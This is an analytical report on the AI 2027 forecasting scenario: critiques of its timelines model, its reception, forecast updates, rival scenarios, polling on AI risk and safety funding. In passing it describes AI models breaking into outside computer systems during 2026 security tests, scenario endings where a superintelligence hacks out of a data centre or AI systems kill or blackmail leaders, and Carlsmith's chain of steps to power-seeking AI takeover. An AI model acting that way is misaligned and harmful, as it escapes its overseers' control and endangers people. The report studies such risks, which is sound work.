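| 15 nanoseconds | 47.8 | 215 months | 45 months |

Making today's AI 60 billion times less capable delays the result by only about a year. When Peter Johnson, the other critic to whom the group paid a bounty, tried this in the full model, the most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The formula gives no meaningful results beyond the 45-month limit, and when titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the answer included the square root of minus one.

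The AI Futures Project replied to Johnson that it had never meant the curve to apply to a much weaker system like the one in his example. It also argued that doublings might get easier, because a worker who can manage a week-long project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one, whereas going from an hour-long project to a week-long one requires many.

This is a reasonable defence of using the curve for a short period, but not of the date it produced. The forecasters had chosen 10% without much evidence, and for a system that starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes, this choice alone cut the wait from 54 months to 32. titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve that matched the same data equally well but put the time horizon in 2030 at a few months instead of infinity.

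Another error appeared when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made it only 3 to 30% faster. For a second forecasting method, which the team preferred, the write-up described fitting a curve to test scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had picked themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed their choice.

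The group also promoted the forecast with an incorrect graph, which neither version of the model had produced. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model that matches the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. People who judged progress by the graph would have concluded that AI was about a third behind schedule, when it was slightly ahead of the model's prediction.

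Lifland agreed to remove one argument that actually supported slower progress. He also treated the 10% figure as uncertain and let the acceleration begin later in some runs. titotal still objected to the revised curve, and the group published a new model in December 2025.

### Readers in America and China

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, by the AI Futures Project's count, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on a *New York Times* podcast and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected AI researchers, recommended the scenario. A YouTube video about it later got millions of views. These numbers measure attention, and nobody knows how many visitors read all 71 pages.

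The scenario attracted much less attention in China, at least at first. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first few days. A thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had 155,480 views, but two videos had 105 and 844 views, and one blog post had 24.

Many Chinese readers also saw incomplete versions of the scenario. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream news sites, gave a timeline that omitted every event involving China. Someone posted the first part of the Patel interview with Chinese subtitles, but not the later parts about the race with China and AI systems with the wrong goals. The original website remained accessible in China, so it is unclear whether the writers were censoring themselves or following instructions. On Zhihu, where people discussed the full plot, many complained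 that it made China the villain. A scenario about two rival countries may therefore work poorly as a warning in one of them, which is a problem if the remedy is a treaty between them.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He also wanted the Pope to play a bigger part in debates about AI.

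Few risk scenarios reach a reader as powerful as Vance, but the interview doesn't show that reading AI 2027 changed what he did. His answer resembles the reasoning that leads to disaster in the story, where the Americans keep going because they fear falling behind China. A reader can find the plot plausible and still decide that winning the race is safest. Vance had also talked about competition with China before the scenario came out, so he may have seen it as support for a view he already held.

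The AI Futures Project didn't expect public concern about AI to easily make it a top public priority. In its scenario, only 4% of Americans tell Gallup in 2027 that AI is the country's most important problem, even though AI can hack on its own by then. When a reviewer thought this was too low, the group pointed out that 1% had named climate change in the real Gallup poll, although many people worry about it.

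### The year in the title

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the team's modal year, and their medians were later. According to Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time Kokotajlo changed his median to 2028, the draft was nearly finished, and moving every date would have been a lot of work.

There is also a more general reason why the dates in a detailed story tend to be too early. The AI Futures Project gave the examples of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, any of which could delay AI. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7³, or 34%. The chance of only a crash is 0.3 × 0.7², or 15%, and the same is true of the other two. A story without delays is therefore the most likely one (the mode), but there is a 66% chance of at least one delay, so the median is later.

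The group said within weeks of publication that its median was later than its mode, but someone who had only heard the title wouldn't know this. On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note explaining this to the top of the scenario's page "to prevent misunderstandings". The note didn't prevent another misunderstanding in January 2026, when the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but from 2028, not 2027, and Lifland's median had never been close to 2027.

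People online disagreed about the title of AI 2027. Some thought a title with 2029 or 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer, and that the public would dismiss the warning if 2027 passed uneventfully. Others answered that it's right to warn people that a serious danger may arrive much sooner than they expect, even when the chance is below 50%. That is a good argument for publishing the early date, but a subtitle such as "how it could happen as early as 2027" would have served the same purpose. One person suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out powerful AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

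Experiments with unemployment figures and COVID-19 deaths suggest that a range like this would have reduced trust in the team only slightly. But a less exact title might have attracted fewer readers, and Vance might not have read the scenario.

### Grades and new forecasts

Since December 2025 the group has mainly forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The November 2026 forecast is for a later milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

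| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Pace compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| February 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s | About 65%, later put at 75% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Five months ahead on how much AI speeds up AI research |

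In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff lasts from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, so it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to be somewhat later because computing power and staff numbers would probably grow more slowly.

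The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The team predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging across categories of prediction gave about 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they preferred the lower figure.

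A critic pointed out that the 65% grade relied heavily on test scores and data centres, because by the group's own estimates AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as predicted. This weakens the grade, since the takeoff happens only if AI greatly speeds up research.

But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

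In August the group added a method that avoids the problem with infinity. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's best guess was that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model combines three methods and gave Kokotajlo a median of November 2027.

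The August update also gave ranges. Kokotajlo put the chance of an automated coder at 10% by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Their medians were only about two years apart, but their 90% dates were 40 years apart, and a headline with one date from each would have left this out.

The biggest change came on November 10, 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then. This measure had been the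 furthest behind schedule, and was now about five months ahead.

All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028. They called for an urgent pause, followed by an international agreement. Several simple extrapolations in the post supported a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but most relied on the same recent speed-up or on Anthropic's own figures, so they were far from independent.

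Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check of the scenario that MIT Technology Review published in December. It reports that METR relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of it redacted or based on staff estimates. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but METR could not repeat the trial properly because too few programmers were willing to work without them. Their reluctance is a sign of how useful the tools have become, but it leaves forecasters without a good measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers, which is now the number that matters most to them.

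Other people have graded the scenario too. *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, written by someone with no connection to the AI Futures Project, describes a tracker that gives each prediction one of six grades, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". AI agents collect the evidence every week, and a human approves each change. According to Newsroom America, the consultant Johannes Haus, who tracks 66 claims from the scenario, until recently estimated progress at about 70% of what it predicted.

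MIT Technology Review found that AI 2027 had been largely right about coding, hacking, data centre spending and power use, but much less accurate about society. It had predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, and neither had happened. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that the promised gains in productivity hadn't appeared either. The missing protest is the most interesting of these errors for the claim that scenarios raise concern, because AI 2027 overestimated how many people would march against AI by now.

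Running a little behind schedule is a good result compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies.

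This record is a reason to take the forecast dates seriously, but it doesn't show whether a superhuman AI would turn against people. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute give a 26% chance that automated research will lead to a very fast year of AI progress by the end of 2027, and a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

### Other scenarios

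The AI Futures Project planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternatives to AI 2027, and Kokotajlo encouraged people to change the story from the point where they stopped believing it. He told Sun that about 15 people entered the contest and that most of the entries were poor. In one, life carried on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope led to global government.

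Sceptics could also bet against the scenario, which took much less work than writing their own. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not outdo the best programmers by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. He offered to pay $800 if he lost in return for $100 if he won, odds worth taking only for someone at least 89% sure of winning.

Yitzi used AI 2027 as the starting point for *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, an early response in which a market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay powerful AI into the next decade. The AI Futures Project said this could happen, but doubted that all the delays would happen together.

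The most thorough alternative came from the Centre for Future Generations. Its researchers chose five scenarios based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", the leading company gambles on a huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the result disappoints, AI shares collapse, and cheap, modest AI comes into everyday use. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and criminals use it for a wave of hacking.

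In "Take-off", American and Chinese superintelligences end up running most of the world. One ending is prosperous, though people have little influence left. In the other, AI systems with conflicting goals kill or blackmail political leaders and then build a successor to serve all the systems, while humans live on in a few protected zones.

Readers can use the dates in these scenarios to rule some out, even though the scenarios aren't forecasts and can't be wrong in the way that AI 2027 can. In "Plateau", AI runs short of good data and progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but Todd's review found that all four main sources of progress were still working. Officials who used the set in 2025 could now reasonably give that scenario less weight.

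AI 2040 also grew out of AI 2027. In 2025 Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was working on a "policy playbook" that would add more branches to the original story, showing what should happen instead of what probably would. The group published AI 2040 as a separate scenario in July 2026, subtitled "Plan A". By November, Lifland and colleagues were citing it as the kind of international agreement that should follow a pause. They had given the plan little chance of happening, and by their new forecast there was much less time left to negotiate it.

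Neither AI 2040 nor CFG's set seems to have attracted as much attention as AI 2027, although neither organisation appears to have published comparable readership figures. The Citrini scenario, which many people blamed for a fall in share prices, is more likely to have done so. AI 2027 probably benefited from being first, from a famous blogger's prose and from a former OpenAI employee's name. If so, ten more scenarios of similar quality wouldn't attract ten times the attention.

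The scenarios are also less independent than they may appear. AI 2040 comes from the same group as AI 2027, and *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* is a variation on it. CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for advice, though it adds that its advisers don't necessarily endorse the results. Its researchers reached a wider range of futures, so they clearly didn't just copy. But a reader who finds a race between America and China in most of the scenarios shouldn't count each one as separate evidence that such a race will happen.

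### Human choices in the story

Some critics object to the genre more than to the forecasts. According to Sun, the researchers Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that AI 2027 hides how much influence people have over AI, and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy, because forecasters always frame them to suit their own goals.

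Kokotajlo replied that the story is one of many possible paths and is extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. He thought that writing more scenarios would be the best remedy for false certainty, because readers could then see where the paths diverge. The two endings were a start. He also said that the hopeful ending was, as far as he knew, the most detailed positive vision of a future with advanced AI that anyone had written, and he wished optimists would write their own.

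The two endings of AI 2027 show that a decision matters, but a small committee makes it in secret while the public knows little. Readers who aren't on such a committee may well conclude that there is nothing they can do. Retellings can strengthen that impression. The Chinese blogger Liu Wei gave a long and fairly careful account of AI 2027 but left out the slower ending, so his readers saw only the path to disaster.

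Kokotajlo could fairly answer that he was trying to predict what would happen, and that AI companies do make important decisions in private. If he is right, a story in which voters and unions had more power would be more encouraging but less accurate. AI 2040 is a better answer to the critics because it describes governments choosing to slow down and shows how they could.

Kokotajlo worried more about the objection that a scenario about a race may encourage people to race. He expected AI companies to quote AI 2027 to investors and to use the Chinese rival in the scenario as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. He told Sun that this kept him up at night a bit, but that the companies would have found another excuse. He compared staying quiet to seeing a bus head for a cliff and not telling the passengers for fear that the driver would accelerate.

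Nobody has tested whether the story makes readers fatalistic, although a test would be fairly easy. Researchers could give some people the fatal ending, some the hopeful one and some both, then ask whether they think governments can still affect the outcome and whether they would write to a politician. If the fatal ending made people more worried but less willing to write, that would be strong evidence for Dai and Huang's view.

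## Polls and grant records on AI risk

AI 2027 overestimated how many people would march against AI, but marching takes more conviction than telling a pollster you are worried. If scenarios raise public concern on a large scale, polls using the same question before and after publication should show it. Our World in Data notes that such polls are rare, because most surveys of opinion on AI cover only one point in time.

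### Worry about extinction

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could bring the human race to an end. These are the shares who were very or somewhat concerned:

| Poll | Concerned | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | ChatGPT (November 2022); open letter calling for a six-month pause (March 2023) |
| November 2023 | 43% | Experts' statement on the risk of extinction (May 2023) |
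| December 2024 | 36% | *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) |
| March 2025 | 37% | Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model (January 2025) |
| June 2025 | 43% | AI 2027 (April 2025) |
| April 2026 | 45% | Citrini's scenario (February 2026) |

The first figure is from a YouGov poll of 20,810 people, and the second is from YouGov (2023). MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the figure for December 2024. YouGov (2025) covers both 2025 polls, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest result.

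The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is weak evidence that the scenario raised concern. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so the rise is barely larger than chance could produce. Americans were also becoming more negative about AI before the scenario came out. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, and reached 47% in June.

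Most of the rise, if it was real, probably had causes other than AI 2027. To raise the national figure by six points within three months, the scenario would have had to turn at least 6% of American adults, or about 16 million people, from unconcerned to concerned. Its website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, some of them from other countries. Podcasts and news reports reached more people, but they would have had to persuade most of those 16 million.

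A national poll can miss a real effect when few adults have heard of the scenario. Suppose 10% of adults hear of it, and the share of them who are concerned rises by five points. The national figure then rises by half a point. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a typical national poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The margin for a change between two such polls is about 4.1 points, about eight times the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change, a pollster would need about 157,000 randomly chosen people in each poll. So polls are good evidence against a very large effect of AI 2027, but they can't rule out a small one.

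YouGov's question also has problems. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible but very unlikely could reasonably answer either "very concerned" or "not at all concerned". YouGov asked the question last of three in April 2023, but in 2026 asked it after many others about AI, including some about deepfakes and lost jobs. Differences between pollsters are as large as most of the changes over time. In 2023, Sentience Institute asked about the same possibility in AIMS, its survey of attitudes to AI, and found that 52% were concerned.

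### A steady average that hides two trends

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
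| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew carried out the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had never used it. By the following summer, people had been hearing about chatbots for months, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and both open letters had made headlines. The letters may have contributed to the rise, but their effect is impossible to separate from that of the technology itself.

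The average has hardly changed since then. But between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by nine points among those aged 50 to 64. A general increase in fear of extinction wouldn't easily explain this pattern. Worry about work fits the rise among young adults better. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% in the same period, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose by only three points.

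Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar change among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The rise after 2025 only returned opinion to roughly where it had been before the scenarios of 2025 and 2026 came out, which weakens the case for crediting them with it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

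### After the 2026 security incidents

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI systems had done things described in risk scenarios. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. If focusing events work as Birkland described, polls that autumn should have shown more concern than polls before the summer.

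The two most comparable polls show almost no increase in concern about the pace of AI development. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that AI was developing too fast.

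But the polls aren't really comparable, because the pollster and the wording both changed. In Pew's February poll, 16% said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's September poll chose one of the three speeds. The share who thought AI was moving too fast stayed the same if the undecided are counted, but fell from 75% to 65% if they are excluded. Neither result is reliable given the differences between the polls.

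Asking the same people both times would be better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned largely the same panel of about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. If the centre repeats its questions, it can see whose opinions changed after the incidents and ask them what they had heard.

Even a clear rise in public concern would have had several possible causes that don't depend on anyone having read a scenario. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) mention in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and that data centres had become an issue in major election races. PBS News (2026) reports in *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that Americans had grown more concerned over the past year about AI's impact on the environment.

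### British opinion

British polls also show a sharp rise in concern about AI in 2023. YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share who chose robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, but 17% in mid-2023, shortly after the experts' statement. No other cause on the list rose in those 15 months. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

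The timing makes this some of the better evidence that a public warning can change opinion, though ChatGPT was also released between the two polls. The same survey found that Britons were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetimes, so the warnings may have changed which danger came to mind without making extinction seem more likely.

Media attention alone did little to change what Britons first thought of when AI came up in autumn 2023. Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit that November, and newspapers were again full of warnings about humanity's future. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% of Britons thought first of human survival, compared with 17% earlier in the year, while 50% thought first of AI's effects on everyday life, compared with 52% earlier.

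Later British polls asked different questions, so the 75% who told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity can't be compared with the 17% who chose AI from a list. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten respondents agreed with the 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. They may have found the forecast plausible without having heard of it before, so the result doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

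### Many people worry, but few put AI first

How important the public considers AI risk depends heavily on the question pollsters ask. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentions AI. The nearest category in *Most Important Problem*, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1% or less in every month from April to September 2026.

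Gallup's method probably understates concern, because someone who fears losing their job to AI might answer "unemployment". Lists of possible answers have the opposite problem, since they remind people of dangers they weren't thinking about. In an August 2025 poll by YouGov (2025), 16% of Americans chose AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, from a list that also included zombies and the death of all bees. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, suggests that open questions may better show which threats people already have in mind.

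Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Overall, 25% of respondents thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. The other 4% who made AI a priority didn't expect extinction, and they were about one in 18 of the 73% who didn't. Rounding makes these figures uncertain, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. Campaigners who persuade more voters that extinction is likely might therefore gain very few who vote on the issue.

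Some of those voters may think politicians can't do anything about extinction, or that it is centuries away. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened.

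Voters also cared strongly about other issues. Before the November 2026 elections, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that voters ranked the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the most important issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns in an AP-NORC survey, although 72% of respondents in a separate poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that people most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues, although 38% saw more risks than benefits in AI and only 13% saw more benefits than risks.

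Politicians also have little to gain from the issue so far. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. A party that won over that last group would have a reason to make AI a priority even if few voters called it one.

### Large commitments to AI safety

Funding doesn't have to wait for voters. For years, the largest private funder of AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several of the best-known commitments to AI safety and policy came before AI 2027:

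| Date | Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy grant to found an AI and security policy centre at Georgetown University | $55 million |
| April 2023 | British government taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | £100 million |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy call for technical safety research | About $40 million |

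The British government announced the taskforce's funding a month after the letter calling for a pause, but also six weeks after GPT-4's release. The experts' statement on extinction came more than a month after the announcement, so it can't have caused the funding. The government at first said the taskforce would build up Britain's own AI abilities, and only later made testing for dangers its main task.

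It is difficult to decide how much of each grant to count in yearly totals of AI risk funding. The grant to OpenAI was for safety, but the company later did more than any other to start the current AI race. The Georgetown centre studies many questions of security and technology besides the risk of losing control of AI.

Anyone adding up AI risk funding also has to decide which year to count a grant in. In its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, Convergence Analysis, which does scenario planning for AI, counted about $800,000 as raised in 2024, but $300,000 of that fulfilled earlier commitments from funders. Totals based on funders' announcements would put the $300,000 in an earlier year, while totals based on what recipients received would put it in 2024. Combining the two kinds of record would count it twice.

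Public grant records also omit anonymous donors and most research inside AI companies. The company research belongs in a separate total. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and some of the work also improves their products, since a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. Their public commitments are not a reliable measure of spending either. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

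### Grants that mention a scenario

A funder's stated reason for a grant can be better evidence than its timing. The clearest example is a $30,000 grant from a programme run by Scott Alexander to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Centre for Future Generations writes scenarios and explains them to policymakers in the European Union. *AI Futures Project*, an archive page with extracts from Alexander's blog, quotes the announcement. Alexander explained that Americans' response to AI 2027 was encouraging.

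In this case, AI 2027 evidently did lead to funding. But Alexander had helped write it and already worried about AI, so it didn't bring in a new donor. He cited its reception rather than its arguments, which suggests that AI 2027 persuaded him that scenarios were a good way to reach people. The grant paid for more scenarios and an accompanying dashboard, much as nuclear winter models brought in money for research into nuclear winter.

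The same programme gave $5,000 to a project with nearly the opposite purpose, to pay for the computing needed to have AI write about five thousand novels in which AI behaves well. Some critics argue that stories about dangerous AI could make real AI more dangerous, because AI systems learn from published text. The AI Futures Project and Alexander wrote a sceptical reply, in which they joked that if this were true, someone could solve the problem by writing a few thousand books about AI behaving well. Aaron Silverbook then offered to produce the novels.

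Scenario work doesn't reliably attract money. Convergence Analysis reported in March 2025 that its funds would run out in June and that it needed $440,000 to last until the end of the year. Its supporters in 2024 included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $87,000, and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The institute gave $280,000 under a programme on the concentration of power and $77,000 for a conference at which economists and forecasters worked through three AI scenarios. These grants funded scenario work, but that doesn't mean a scenario persuaded the funders to give. AI 2027 came out a few weeks after Convergence's appeal. Comparing later donations to scenario groups with donations to similar groups that don't write scenarios could show whether AI 2027's success helped other scenario groups.

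### Reports for a funder that was already convinced

Open Philanthropy had its own researchers write some of the most detailed models of AI risk. In 2020 one of them, Ajeya Cotra, used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it might take to train "transformative" AI. She then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

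In 2021 Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI that seeks power. He split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, building powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem worth using (40%).
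4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. They end up taking power permanently from almost all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Halving any one of them would halve the result. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also published reviews by outside readers, whose estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 77%. The highest estimate came from Nate Soares, who objected that a chain of steps like this makes a risk look too small.

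Neither report can explain why Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, then its head, made AI a priority in 2016, when he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million the following year, well before Cotra or Carlsmith published anything on the question.

Scenario models can still affect how quickly an already convinced funder spends and what it funds, but a count of new donors would miss both effects. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend before transformative AI arrives. If it expects to have 30 years, it can spend about $33 million a year. If a new model leads it to expect only 20, it can spend $50 million a year. It could also change what it funds, since training new researchers makes more sense when they have time to finish their degrees.

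In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its AI forecasts. The fund estimated a 15% chance that, if advanced AI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it with catastrophic results. Two months later Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, and the fund closed without awarding the prizes.

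The collapse cut off a major source of AI safety funding for reasons unrelated to estimates of the danger. Moskovitz's fortune also fluctuated, as Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of its share value in 2022 and had more than recovered by early 2024. Growth in grants after that could reflect donors' greater wealth as much as greater concern about AI.

Progress in AI makes these causes even harder to separate. It raises the value of shares in AI companies, which some safety donors own, and it leads to incidents and to forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner. Funding and alarming forecasts could therefore rise together even if no donor read the forecasts. Funders could make their decisions easier to interpret by recording in advance, as the Future Fund did, which estimates matter to them and how much those estimates would have to change before they spent differently.
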